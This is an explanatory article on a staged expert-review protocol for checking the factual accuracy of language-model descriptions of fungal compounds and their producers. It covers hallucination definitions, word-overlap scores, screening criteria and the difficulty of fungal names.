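# Staged expert review of factual accuracy in scientific text written by language models

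## Generated scientific descriptions and the 2024 review protocol

Staged expert review is a procedure for checking scientific text generated by a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which word comes next. Given the name of a chemical compound, a gene or an organism, a language model will produce a paragraph that usually reads well but may not be true. Checking the facts takes someone who knows the field and has time to look things up. Staged review does the quickest checks first, so that the specialist spends no time on text that a quicker check has ruled out.

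Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, scientific knowledge and factuality*, worked out such an order for chemical compounds and the fungi that produce them, in the context of antibiotic discovery. Fungi make many compounds with biological effects, such as penicillin. A laboratory looking for new antibiotics needs to know which compounds chemists have already described, which fungus makes each one and which have shown antibiotic activity. Otherwise it may rediscover a known compound. This information is spread across more papers than anyone can read, and a model trained on them might offer a quick way to find it. In an earlier preprint with the same main title, Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model can serve as a knowledge base.

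One of the collected outputs contains a factual error that nothing in its grammar or vocabulary reveals. BioGPT-large, a model that Microsoft trained on 15 million abstracts from the biomedical index PubMed, described the compound chloromonilicin as a new antibiotic, active against certain bacteria and fungi, from a strain of the bacterial genus *Streptomyces*. Chloromonilicin actually comes from a fungus, *Monilinia fructicola*.

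### Entity, relation, factuality, hallucination

Wysocka and colleagues use the example sentence "Aspergillus fumigatus produces festuclavine". *Aspergillus fumigatus* is a mould and festuclavine is an alkaloid. Both are entities, meaning things that a text names and that a database or paper can identify. "Produces" states a relation between them. The sentence is factual if it agrees with the scientific literature, a database or another trusted source.

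Published research agrees with the generated sentence about festuclavine. *Copper starvation induces antimicrobial isocyanide integrated into two distinct biosynthetic pathways* reports that the mould stops making festuclavine when researchers delete a single gene, *dmaW*, which encodes an enzyme needed early in the pathway. *Natural products in the predatory defence of the filamentous fungal pathogen* traces the pathway from the amino acid tryptophan through the intermediate chanoclavine-I aldehyde to festuclavine. An expert who finds either paper can mark the sentence true.

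BioGPT, the smaller version of BioGPT-large, named *Aspergillus terreus* as the fungus that produces the compound fumitremorgin C. The sentence is well formed, and both the fungus and the compound exist, but the relation between them is false. The fungus on record for fumitremorgin C is again *Aspergillus fumigatus*, supported by ten references.

The definition of factuality requires a source, so a relation that is true in nature but unpublished cannot pass. This seems acceptable for text that is supposed to report the literature, but a "not factual" verdict can mean either that a source contradicts the claim or that the reviewer found no support for it.

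In this protocol, a hallucination is an output that passes the first screen for readable and relevant text but then fails a fact check. This excludes gibberish and irrelevant text, such as the line about the main protagonists of a series that GPT-2 produced when prompted with the compound name myriocin, which gave a chemist nothing to verify. Wysocka and colleagues also separate major hallucinations, which concern the description of the compound or its link to a fungus, from minor ones, such as a wrong date of first isolation, but the yes/no verdicts do not record this difference.

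### Factuality and faithfulness

Researchers use "hallucination" both for text that contradicts its source and for text that is false, so they can disagree about whether a sentence is a hallucination. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked for his address, the model answers that he is fictional and has none. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open question answering might not, because it is true.

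The first of these people is asking about faithfulness, which is agreement with a source that the model received. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes the same distinction between faithfulness to the supplied source and factuality, which is agreement with knowledge of the world. A text can have either without the other. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summarisation, gives the example of a passage that claims water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is factual but unfaithful to the passage. By the same reasoning, a summary that repeats the claim is faithful but false.

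Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often summaries were unfaithful to their source but still factually correct. Their annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and marked every span that the article did not support, even if it was true. For the best of the four systems, 26.9% of the summaries were faithful. Another 7.8% contained unsupported material that all three annotators judged to be true, but most of the unsupported material was wrong.

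The prompts in the compound study consist of a compound's name and at most a few more words, so reviewers can assess factuality but not faithfulness to a source. Some later authors would object to calling the failures hallucinations. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, criticises earlier classifications for not separating hallucination from low factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes a similar distinction because factuality needs an outside authority, while hallucination can be defined by whether a response matches the evidence the model was meant to use. On that view, Wysocka and colleagues are counting factual errors and calling them hallucinations. The choice of term doesn't change the counts, but readers who compare "hallucination rates" across papers need to know which of the two each paper measured.

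Liu and colleagues define hallucination broadly enough to cover both uses, and their definition helps specify what the protocol does. Let *C(y)* be the set of single claims in an output *y* produced in response to a prompt *x*. The reference world *W* is whatever counts as the truth for the task, and *P* is a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Under *W* and *P*, each claim *c* gets a value *T(x, c)* of true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if *T(x, c)* = false for at least one *c* in *C(y)*.

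For the compound study, *W* is the scientific literature together with the databases. One false claim makes the whole output a hallucination, which amounts to all-or-nothing scoring. Wysocka and colleagues' protocol is stricter about unknown claims. It counts a sentence as true only when a source for it exists, whereas Liu and colleagues would only mark such a claim as unknown.

### Why word overlap cannot do the job

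Having a program compare the generated text with a reference text would be more convenient than expert review. The best-known scores for this are the ROUGE family, designed for judging summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. In its usual form, ROUGE-1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

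If the reference is "Aspergillus fumigatus produces fumitremorgin C", the false sentence "Aspergillus terreus produces fumitremorgin C" shares four of its five words and scores 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.80. The true sentence "Fumitremorgin C is a metabolite of A. fumigatus" has eight words and shares only three, so it scores 2 × 3 / (8 + 5) = 0.46. The false sentence scores higher because every word has the same weight, even though one wrong word makes the sentence false. In a scientific description, that word is very often the name of an entity.

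In a study by Maynez and colleagues, several automatic scores also correlated only weakly with annotators' judgements of factuality. The three ROUGE scores had correlations between 0.095 and 0.125, where 1 means perfect agreement in ranking. BERTScore, which compares words by learned similarity of meaning instead of exact match, had a correlation of 0.116. The highest correlation, 0.264, came from a program that estimates whether the source document logically implies the summary.

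*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) repeated the exercise for short factual questions. Three annotators judged 200 answers from a small open model, and ROUGE's agreement with them was 0.142, compared with 0.723 for another language model acting as judge. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge model disagreed, so the gap is probably narrower on ordinary answers. In a second result, which does not depend on that sample, answers longer than about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) scored below the usual ROUGE cut-off of 0.3 whether or not they were correct. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of factuality evaluation, likewise concludes that neither word-overlap nor semantic-similarity scores measure factual correctness.

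Obscure compounds also present a more basic obstacle. An expert has to write or vouch for the reference description used to calculate an overlap score, which takes up the time the score was meant to save.

### The protocol as a series of yes/no checks

The protocol therefore leaves the verdict to people and focuses on the order of their work. It covers two tasks. In Task 1, the model must define a compound, and in Task 2, it must name a fungus that produces that compound. For each output, reviewers work down the list below and stop at the first "no".

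- STEP 1, the first screen: is the text fluent, relevant to the prompt and coherent? A reviewer without domain expertise can answer this.
- STEP 2A, the entity check (Task 2 only): does the fungus that the model named really produce the compound? From here on the reviewer must be an expert.
- STEP 2B, the description check: does everything else in the output agree with the literature?
- STEP 3, the specificity check: is the true output as specific as the prompt requires?

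Task 1 has one factuality step, STEP 2, while Task 2 has two, 2A and 2B, because the prompts differ. A Task 1 prompt to define aphidicolin already contains the one entity that matters, so the expert judges the definition as a whole, and all of it fails if it names a wrong fungus. In Task 2 the fungus is the answer, so the expert checks its name first. If the name is wrong, the protocol treats the relation as failed, however accurate the surrounding text is.

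STEP 3 exists because it is easy for a vague description to be correct. For example, BioGPT described ergosterol as a natural product with a wide range of biological activities. The reviewers accepted this as factual, but it would also be true of many other compounds.

### The study

To test the protocol, Wysocka and colleagues needed relations they could verify. They took pairs of compounds and fungi from Wikidata, an open database whose "found in taxon" property links compounds to the organisms that contain them. They took the classification of the fungi from MycoBank, a register of fungal names, and information on antibiotic activity from ChEBI, a curated database of chemicals of biological interest. They used only compounds with ChEBI's three-star review status.

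They first paired fungi with antibiotic compounds they produce, adding the pairs with the most references first until they had 100 different fungi, which gave 123 pairs. They then added 123 pairs of the same fungi with compounds that have no antibiotic activity, again starting with the best documented, for a total of 246.

From these they drew a small random sample of ten compounds, five with antibiotic activity and five without. The ten compounds belong to 23 pairs. Ergosterol, a common component of fungal cell membranes, accounts for eight of them, while six of the compounds have only one recorded fungus each. Every pair has between two and ten references. They wanted well-documented pairs so that any model trained on PubMed would have had a chance to learn the relations. This makes the test easier than real use, since a researcher is more likely to need help with a compound that few people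 have written about.

The team wrote 15 prompts. Four ask for a definition and consist of the compound's name alone or the name followed by "is", "is a compound" or "is a substance". The other eleven are unfinished sentences about the compound's origin. Five of these don't specify the kind of organism, as in "is isolated from", and six mention fungi to steer the model, as in "is produced by the fungus". The models received no worked examples or documents to consult.

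Eleven models completed the prompts:

- GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, from OpenAI
- GPT-neo and Bloom, two openly available general models
- BioGPT and BioGPT-large
- Llama 2 from Meta, in three sizes

Combining fifteen prompts, ten compounds and eleven models produced 1,650 outputs. The older models stopped after 30 tokens, while ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had no length limit. This makes the models harder to compare under all-or-nothing scoring, because a longer text has more opportunities for error.

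Two experts reviewed the outputs independently, one with a doctorate in microbiology and chemistry, the other with a doctorate in biochemical pharmacology. Both had helped to design the study and had practised with the criteria beforehand. They carried out every step themselves, including the first screen that the protocol intends for non-experts, so the reported saving in expert effort was calculated from the counts. They had few disagreements and settled them by discussion. The 2023 preprint, which included one more model, Galactica, reports 22 disagreements among 1,690 outputs.

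OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and the newest of the eleven models date from 2023, so their error rates do not show what a model of late 2026 would get wrong. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, a 2026 evaluation of up to 57 models on the traits of microbial species, still describes language models as prone to plausible but incorrect statements. The 2024 study remains useful for its method and for its counts of how many outputs passed each check.

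The totals for all eleven models follow, with pass rates in brackets. A check's pass rate is the percentage of outputs reaching it that pass.

| | Task 1: define the compound | Task 2: name the fungus |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs generated | 440 | 1,210 |
| Passed STEP 1 | 295 (67%) | 650 (54%) |
| Passed STEP 2A | no such check | 249 (38%) |
| Passed STEP 2 or 2B | 94 (32%) | 154 (62%) |
| Passed STEP 3 | 85 (90%) | 136 (88%) |

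Under the protocol's definition, the models produced 201 hallucinations in Task 1 and 496 in Task 2. Reviewers identified 401 of the Task 2 hallucinations at the entity check and the other 95 at the description check. These totals combine models that performed very differently. GPT-2 named no fungus in any of its 110 Task 2 outputs, while GPT-4 stated a correct relation in 48 of its 110.

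## The first screen: fluency, relevance to the prompt and coherence

In the first screen, the reviewer judges whether the text is fluent, coherent and relevant to the prompt, and leaves factual accuracy to the expert. This screen removed 145 of the 440 definitions in Task 1 and 560 of the 1,210 answers in Task 2.

### What the reviewer looks for

Fluency covers grammar and style. Bloom, for example, produced repetitive text. The repetitions may be grammatical, but they add no information, and a reviewer can reject the text without knowing anything about the compound it describes.

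Relevance means that the text answers the prompt. GPT-2's line about the protagonists of a series fails here because a reader would not learn what myriocin is. The reviewers also rejected a text on myriocin at this step from Llama 2-70B, a far larger and newer model.

A text is coherent if each sentence makes sense and adjacent sentences connect. Within a sentence, the predicate, which states a property or relation, must suit its arguments, the things it applies to. "Produces", for example, needs something that can make things and something that can be made. The invented sentence "The year 1972 produces festuclavine" therefore fails, while BioGPT's false claim that *Aspergillus terreus* produces fumitremorgin C passes, because fungi can produce compounds. A text that moves without explanation from an antibiotic to a football club is incoherent even if every sentence makes sense.

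This last criterion is harder for a non-expert to judge than it looks. A chemist who reads another invented sentence, "Festuclavine infects wheat", sees at once that an alkaloid cannot infect anything, but a reader who doesn't know the word may think festuclavine is a fungus and find the sentence sensible. A one-line note that festuclavine is a chemical compound would fix this particular case. Without the note, the reviewer will probably pass the sentence on, which takes a few minutes of the expert's time. Rejecting a good output because it is hard to read is a worse mistake, since the expert never sees that output.

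Clear instructions can reduce that risk. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that compares two texts for fluency, and most of them would suit a human reviewer equally well. Under these instructions, a false sentence can be fluent if it reads smoothly. Dense, specialised prose can also be fully fluent, and the judge must not mark it down for being difficult. Stray symbols and corrupted formatting count against a text, but being off-topic does not, because relevance has a separate score.

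Wysocka and colleagues' 2024 protocol instead combines the three criteria into one yes/no verdict. This is quick, but a "no" doesn't show whether the model wrote bad English or answered the wrong question, and there is no grade for small faults. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025), a collection of generated answers about research papers in language technology, has a middle grade for minor language problems and records factual correctness separately. An otherwise useful description of a compound with a misplaced article seems to belong in that middle grade, and a reviewer following the 2024 protocol would do well to pass it.

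### Pass rates by model, and answers that decline

In Task 1, 11 of GPT-2's 40 definitions passed, compared with all 40 from ChatGPT and all 40 from GPT-4. Of the 320 definitions from the other eight models, 204 (64%) passed.

In Task 2, ChatGPT passed 103 times out of 110, while GPT-4, the stronger model, surprisingly passed only 87 times. The other nine models together passed 460 times out of 990, or 46%. In some of its 23 rejected outputs, GPT-4 asked for more context instead of naming a fungus, so its lower pass rate does not mean its writing had become worse.

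The prompts may be partly responsible. Unfinished sentences suit a model that simply continues text. GPT-4 was trained for conversation, so without worked examples it may reasonably treat "is isolated from" as an incomplete question.

A declined answer fails the first screen and so lowers the model's pass rate, but the protocol does not count it as a hallucination. This is roughly right, though the choice of denominator matters a good deal. GPT-4 stated a correct relation 48 times, which is 44% of all its Task 2 outputs but 55% of those that passed the first screen. Someone deciding whether GPT-4 is worth asking at all needs the lower figure, while someone deciding how far to trust a readable answer they already have needs the higher one.

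Test sets often treat a missing answer as harshly as a wrong one. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a set of Korean multiple-choice questions, scores a response without an answer as incorrect, even if the model only reached its length limit. The correct option in a multiple-choice test is always among those shown, so a model has little reason to decline. A request for context about an obscure compound is different because it misleads nobody and takes seconds to read, whereas it takes an expert to spot an answer that confidently names the wrong fungus.

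Ignoring declined answers would also be a mistake, because a model that declined every prompt would then have a perfect record. The simplest solution is to count declined answers separately. The reviewer marks the output as declined, which takes no extra expertise, and does not pass it to the next stage. The report then gives the number of declined answers alongside the number of failures.

### Whether non-experts can do the screening

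How much expert time the protocol saves depends partly on whether non-experts can do the first screen. In the study, the two experts did it themselves, so their verdicts show how many outputs an expert would reject for bad form, but not whether a non-expert would reject the same ones. Having a few non-experts screen the same 1,650 outputs and comparing their verdicts with the experts' would be a cheap, direct test. Until someone runs it, the evidence has to come from related studies.

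Some evidence suggests that people can largely agree on what reads well, at least outside science. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a study of human and generated text in Hindi, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.719 for fluency. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters after allowing for chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The same annotators reached only 0.54 when judging whether a person or a model had written the text.

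Readers from outside a scientific field may reward simplicity at the expense of precision. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from other technical disciplines compared scientific summaries with versions simplified by a language model, and found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements. But the model had sometimes made the text easier by replacing exact terms, such as "NP-hard", with general paraphrases. In a description of a compound, the exact term may be the only useful part. A reviewer at the first screen should therefore judge whether the text is well formed, not whether it is pleasant to read.

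The case against asking non-experts to judge truth is much stronger. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 medical questions from an online health platform. Four physicians rated the answers, and 44% were classed as low-accuracy, meaning that most of the ratings for each of these answers were "maybe" or worse. The researchers then showed 300 members of the public a mixture of accurate answers, inaccurate answers and answers from doctors.

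Participants rated how well they understood each answer on a five-point scale. The model's inaccurate answers averaged 4.56 and its accurate ones 4.53, while the doctors' answers averaged 4.32. Length and reading difficulty did not differ significantly between the groups, so they gave readers little help in telling the answers apart. Participants also found the inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice. The model is now old, and "low accuracy" includes answers that were merely doubtful. But newer models write at least as fluently, and that fluency is unlikely to make their errors easier to see.

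*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also found that evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 participants scored fluent false texts 6.28 on average and true texts 5.78. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows that participants failed to tell the two apart, but not that people prefer the false version.

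A scientific education does not necessarily make a reader more sceptical. *Generics in science communication* (2026) measured how credible several groups found generics about research, which are unqualified general statements in the present tense. Most definitions of a compound take this form. Psychologists and biomedical researchers were more sceptical than laypeople, but scientists from other fields were not. A physicist recruited to screen descriptions of fungal compounds may therefore be as trusting as a layperson.

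In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, however, patients gave language models' health answers a median of 5 for comprehensibility but only 4 for medical accuracy, so they did not assume that clear answers were correct. These were opinions about such answers in general, and a person who distrusts chatbots can still miss the error in a particular paragraph.

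A more serious challenge comes from *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which found that crowds of non-experts could judge the truth of publicly available statements, often in agreement with professional fact-checkers. They searched for evidence and consulted several sources, and combining their judgements improved the result. This suggests that non-experts can do more than they do in the 2024 protocol when the evidence is easy to find and read. But the evidence on whether *Monilinia fructicola* makes chloromonilicin is in specialist papers, which are harder for them to find and read. Having several people search for it would also slow down the first screen, which is a quick reading.

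Paid online workers cannot be assumed to read the text they screen. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports spending almost £800 on crowd annotations of summaries, with pilots, participant selection and a bonus for passing an attention check. Only 24% of the workers passed the check, although the researchers had designed it to be simple and visible. They concluded that crowdworkers are unsuitable for long texts that call for subjective judgement. Boredom would have been less of a problem with the older models' short outputs in the compound study. A laboratory would probably get better results from one careful colleague in another department than from an anonymous crowd.

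### Judging form before seeing the evidence

A reviewer who knows that an answer is wrong may also find its style poor. Kim and colleagues addressed this in *KLEAR* by controlling what annotators could see. GPT-5.5 wrote the questions, an automated audit removed the obviously defective ones, and people reviewed 301 of the rest. The annotators were professional data labelers and native Korean speakers, not specialists in the questions' subjects.

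The reviewers first saw only the question, the answer options and the designated correct answer. They judged whether the Korean read naturally, whether the situation was realistic, and whether something superficial, such as length or grammar, gave the answer away. They were instructed not to check the answer with domain knowledge. They saw the list of facts and rules on which the question rested only after recording these judgments. They then judged whether those facts supported the answer and whether the question required the intended kind of reasoning.

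Wysocka and colleagues' 2024 protocol put form first so that a bad output would go no further. Kim and colleagues used a similar order for a different purpose, to keep the judgement of form independent of the evidence. Their annotators judged all five criteria even when a question had already failed on form, so the order saved no work. A review can serve both aims if a non-expert judges form without seeing any sources and the review stops when the verdict is "no".

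The effect of hiding the answer is less clear. In *M2-Verify*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts check claims about scientific figures. On medical figures, pairs of experts who could not see the official label agreed with each other 65.4% of the time, while experts who could see the label agreed with it 84.9% of the time. Some may have deferred to the label, although Ansari and colleagues attribute the rise to an easier task. For general science, the two rates were almost the same, at 79.6% and 79.2%. These experts were judging content, and the effect on a layperson's opinion of grammar could be smaller or larger. Recording the verdict on form first takes no extra work, so it is worth doing regardless.

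### Whether current models still fail

Language models no longer typically produce gibberish as GPT-2 did. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific passages revised by a language model over the human originals. This preference was strongest for clarity and excitement, but raters still chose the original in a substantial share of cases.

Failures of form still occur, however. In *KLEAR*, 7.0% of the 301 questions failed on readability, more than on any other criterion the annotators judged. All of them had passed the automated audit, which checked for spelling and formatting errors among other things, so the annotators were objecting to something the audit had missed. Anything below the top grade counted as a failure, and the text was Korean, so the figure doesn't estimate how often GPT-5.5 would fail on a short English definition of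 a compound.

English-language medical answers also get mixed marks for clarity. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles*, a 2026 comparison of five chatbots on bone stress injuries, reports median expert scores of 3 or 4 for clarity, while the best scores on other criteria were 5. A text can score 3 for clarity and still be fluent, relevant and coherent, so most of these answers would probably pass the 2024 screen. GPT-4 had already reached 40 out of 40 for English definitions, so the most likely problem for a first-screen reviewer to find in a newer model's output is a declined answer.

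## Checking that the named entity exists and is the right one

In Task 2, an output that passes the first screen goes to an expert for the entity check (STEP 2A). Wysocka and colleagues treat this check as a single yes/no question, but answering it takes several smaller steps. They are easiest in this order:

1. Find the name. The text may mention one fungus, several or none.
2. Look up the exact name in a register, such as MycoBank for fungi, to see whether it exists.
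3. Normalise it, which means matching the name, with its synonyms and spelling variants, to one database record.
4. Check the type. A question about fungi needs a fungus, so a bacterium fails.
5. Compare the fungus with the documented producers of the compound.

Normalising a name before checking that it exists can hide an invention, because many search tools allow for spelling mistakes. BioGPT generated the statement that ergosterol comes from the fungus "Ergoderma lucidum". No such fungus exists, and the name looks like a blend of ergosterol and *Ganoderma lucidum*, a real fungus that does produce it. A tool that returns the closest record would probably offer *Ganoderma lucidum*, and the invented name would then pass as a typing error. Even experts can confuse the two names. In a note on this output, Wysocka and colleagues write that there is no *Ganoderma lucidum* in the literature, presumably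 meaning the invented name, since their own dataset has six references for *Ganoderma lucidum* as a source of ergosterol.

Comparing the named fungus with documented producers is the step that most needs an expert, because the dataset's list of producers is incomplete. It gives one producer of chloromonilicin, *Monilinia fructicola*, but the experts' notes also mention *Alternaria sonchi*. For myriocin it gives only *Ophiocordyceps heteropoda*, yet the experts accepted definitions from ChatGPT and GPT-4 that named *Isaria sinclairii*. If a fungus is missing from the list, the reviewer has to search the literature before rejecting it.

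### A worked example: verrucarin A

Verrucarin A is one of the five compounds in the study with antibiotic activity. The dataset lists four producers:

| Fungus | MycoBank number | References | Latest reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Albifimbria verrucaria* | 815927 | 5 | 2012 |
| *Paramyrothecium roridum* | 815989 | 3 | 2019 |
| *Myrothecium verrucaria* | 245274 | 2 | 2012 |
| *Dendrodochium toxicum* | 283055 | 2 | 2004 |

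GPT-4 usually answered *Myrothecium verrucaria*, an outdated name that still passes because it is in the register, belongs to a fungus and is on the list. In 2016 mycologists split up the genus *Myrothecium* after genetic comparisons showed that its species belonged to several separate lineages. *Unveiling four new taxa and Nigrosynnema natarajanensis comb. nov. in Stachybotryaceae (Hypocreales)* lists thirteen new genera of *Myrothecium*-like fungi, including *Albifimbria* and *Paramyrothecium*. According to Weaver, Hoagland and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomic Evaluation of a Bioherbicidal Isolate of Albifimbria verrucaria, Formerly Myrothecium verrucaria*, the specimen that defines the name *Myrothecium verrucaria* is now classified as *Albifimbria verrucaria*.

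Two of the four rows are therefore the same species under an old and a new name. The latest reference in the *Albifimbria* row dates from 2012, four years before the genus was named, so the papers cited there must have used an older name. Merging the rows leaves three producers of verrucarin A, and at most 22 distinct pairs of compound and fungus in the study instead of 23.

The register numbers do not reveal the duplicate, because MycoBank assigns a number to each name rather than each organism. *Taxonomy and phylogeny of Smaragdiniseta musae sp. nov. and Albifimbria verrucaria (Hypocreales, Stachybotryaceae)* gives the same number for *Albifimbria verrucaria* as the dataset, but the old name has a different number. A reviewer who compared the numbers without looking up synonyms would conclude that the two names referred to different fungi.

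All three sizes of Llama 2 wrongly named *Verrucaria* as the producer of verrucarin A, in four or five of their eleven answers each. *Verrucaria* is a real genus of fungi, so it passes the register and type checks. It also matches the second half of *Myrothecium verrucaria*, and a non-expert could easily take it for an abbreviation. But the first word of a species name is the genus, and the second only identifies a species within that genus. *Verrucaria* alone is a genus of lichen-forming fungi in a different class from *Albifimbria*. These fungi are not documented producers of verrucarin A, so the answer fails at the comparison. At least two models also named *Penicillium verrucosum*, another real fungus with a similar name, which fails for the same reason.

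The protocol also leaves unclear how to score two kinds of answer about verrucarin A. ChatGPT sometimes listed *Myrothecium verrucaria* together with *Stachybotrys chartarum*, *Fusarium oxysporum* and *Alternaria alternata*, three fungi that are not among the four documented producers. GPT-4 sometimes gave only the genus, *Myrothecium*. The experts marked all of both models' answers for this compound as correct.

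Reviewers need to agree on rules for such cases before they start. Requiring every fungus on a list to be right would fit all-or-nothing scoring best, since a chemist might order a culture of any of them. Accepting a correct genus seems reasonable at this step, because the specificity check comes later. But *Myrothecium* has been split into several genera, so readers can no longer tell from that name alone which one is meant.

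### Why fungal names are difficult even for experts

Mycologists have described more than 150,000 species of fungi and continue to rename them. Wysocka and colleagues warn that the literature still contains many synonyms, homonyms (one name for two different fungi), spelling variants and misused names. Some names in the databases are variants or were never validly published. *Stachybotrys chartarum*, one of the fungi in ChatGPT's list, has 132 synonyms, according to *Update on Stachybotrys chartarum*. A reviewer who searches only for a fungus's current name can miss the papers that support a claim and wrongly call it unfounded.

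Replacing the old name with the new one doesn't always solve the problem either. Weaver and colleagues examined a well-studied strain, a candidate for biological weed control, that had been identified as *Myrothecium verrucaria*. After the genus was split, the old name was no longer enough to place the strain, but an analysis of its form and genes showed that it fitted best with *Albifimbria verrucaria*. An expert reading an old paper about a compound from a "*Myrothecium*" strain usually has no culture to test and may have to leave the strain's identity open.

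Teich, Escobari and Rehbein (2026), in *Utilizing large language models to construct a dataset of Württemberg’s 19th-century fauna*, tried to match animal names from old German district descriptions to GBIF, an international biodiversity database. They gave an expert 300 cases, and in 27 of them (9%) the expert could not determine the right species with certainty. One was "Schaumwurm (Cercopis spumaria)". "Cercopis spumaria" is an old scientific name for the meadow spittlebug, but neither it nor "Schaumwurm" was in GBIF.

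For the cases the expert could settle, looking the name up in the database gave an answer 61% of the time, and 92% of those answers were correct. When a language model suggested a modern name for the rest, every case got an answer, but overall accuracy fell to 83%, which implies that the model was right on only about 69% of the names the database could not match. Its mistakes were often near misses, such as confusing the bean goose with the greylag goose. Nineteenth-century German names are probably harder than the fungal names in a modern abstract. Still, a reviewer of fungal names would benefit from a third verdict, "unresolved", which the 2024 protocol does not have.

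Renaming can also mislead the models. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports that taxonomists recently moved the bacterium *Brucella cytisi* from the genus *Ochrobactrum* to *Brucella*, which includes dangerous pathogens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned it to biosafety level 3 instead of the correct level 1, probably because the model judged the species by others in its new genus. Checking the name against a register would not have exposed the error, because the name was real and current.

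### Right and wrong fungi in Task 2

Of the 650 outputs that reached the entity check, 249 named a fungus that the experts accepted as a producer, 303 named a wrong one, and 98 named none.

The protocol counts all 401 failures as hallucinations, which seems too harsh for the 98 answers that named no fungus. GPT-4, for example, never named a fungus for ergosterol but described the compound correctly. Such an answer does not answer the question, but it names no false producer, so it would fit better among the relevance failures at the first screen. Excluding the 98 raises the pass rate of the entity check from 38% to 45%.

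The models differed widely, as these counts show. GPT-2 is not in the table because it named no fungus.

| Model | Outputs naming a fungus | Outputs naming a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 56 (73%) |
| BioGPT-large | 74 | 44 (59%) |
| Llama 2-70B | 62 | 31 (50%) |
| ChatGPT | 101 | 49 (49%) |
| GPT-3 | 56 | 26 (46%) |
| Llama 2-13B | 49 | 14 (29%) |
| BioGPT | 57 | 15 (26%) |
| Bloom | 12 | 3 (25%) |
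| Llama 2-7B | 36 | 7 (19%) |
| GPT-neo | 28 | 4 (14%) |

ChatGPT almost always named a fungus and was wrong about half the time. BioGPT-large named one less often but was more reliable when it did. GPT-4 named 77 fungi, and Wysocka and colleagues counted 21 of them as wrong. This contradicts the statement in their discussion that GPT-4 produced only names of fungi that make the compounds.

Some errors follow patterns that a reviewer can learn to expect. GPT-3 often built the organism's name from the compound's name. For instance, its definition of myriocin attributed the compound to "the fungus Streptomyces myriocin". The species is made up, and *Streptomyces* is a genus of bacteria, so the answer fails both the register check and the type check. Names built this way appeared in 39% of GPT-3's wrong answers in Task 1.

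GPT-3 may have picked up this habit from chemistry, because chemists often name a compound after its source. Alternariol does come from *Alternaria alternata*, and aphidicolin from *Cephalosporium aphidicola*. GPT-3 did better on alternariol than on any other compound. A reviewer therefore cannot judge whether an answer is right by whether the compound's name resembles the organism's.

BioGPT tended to default to a familiar name, *Aspergillus*, which it gave in 45 of the 57 outputs that named a fungus. Of those 45 answers, 11 were correct according to the study's text and 13 according to its table, so at most 29% were right. This is no better than answering "*Aspergillus*" every time, which would be right 30% of the time because three of the ten compounds have a documented producer in this genus. GPT-4 named the genus 21 times and was right 15 times.

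Wysocka and colleagues attribute BioGPT's tendency to name *Aspergillus* to the training text, since a PubMed search for the genus returns almost 60,000 records. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on different text. A reviewer has reason to be suspicious when a model gives the same well-known organism for many different compounds.

GPT-4, ChatGPT and BioGPT-large all failed to recognise conidiogenone, the compound in the prompt. They seem to have misunderstood it and often wrote about conidiation, the process by which many fungi form spores. PubMed has nine results for conidiogenone, 346 for conidiogenesis and 6,047 for conidiation. A text about spore formation can name a real fungus and describe it accurately, so the reviewer should check that the text is about the right compound before looking up the fungus.

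Huang, Long and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with obscure genes in *SciHorizon-GENE*. In preliminary tests for their set of questions about human genes, models frequently made up descriptions when the databases held little information. The set therefore includes questions for which the databases record no value, and the only correct response is that there is no right answer. A laboratory could test a model in the same way by adding a few compounds with no known producer to its prompts.

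### Checking names against ontologies

Hamed, Crimi and colleagues (2025), in *From knowledge generation to knowledge verification*, also checked names before relations, but they used a program and worked on a much larger scale. They asked ChatGPT for pairs of terms linking a disease to a drug, symptom or gene, and obtained about 13,000 pairs. They also asked for each term's identifier from an ontology, a structured vocabulary that gives every concept a standard name, a code and often a list of synonyms. The program then searched for each term in the matching ontology, such as ChEBI for drugs.

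Between 97% and 99% of the disease terms matched a name or synonym, as did 96% of the genetic processes, 91% of the drugs and 80% of the gene names. Only 61% of the symptoms matched.

Many of the unmatched symptoms were real, so the low match rate reflects the matching method more than ChatGPT's knowledge of symptoms. ChatGPT tended to use everyday language, such as "facial redness" where the ontology has "inflammation". It also added detail, as in "rapid weight loss" for "weight loss", or combined two symptoms in one phrase. Differences in punctuation and missing synonyms also prevented matches.

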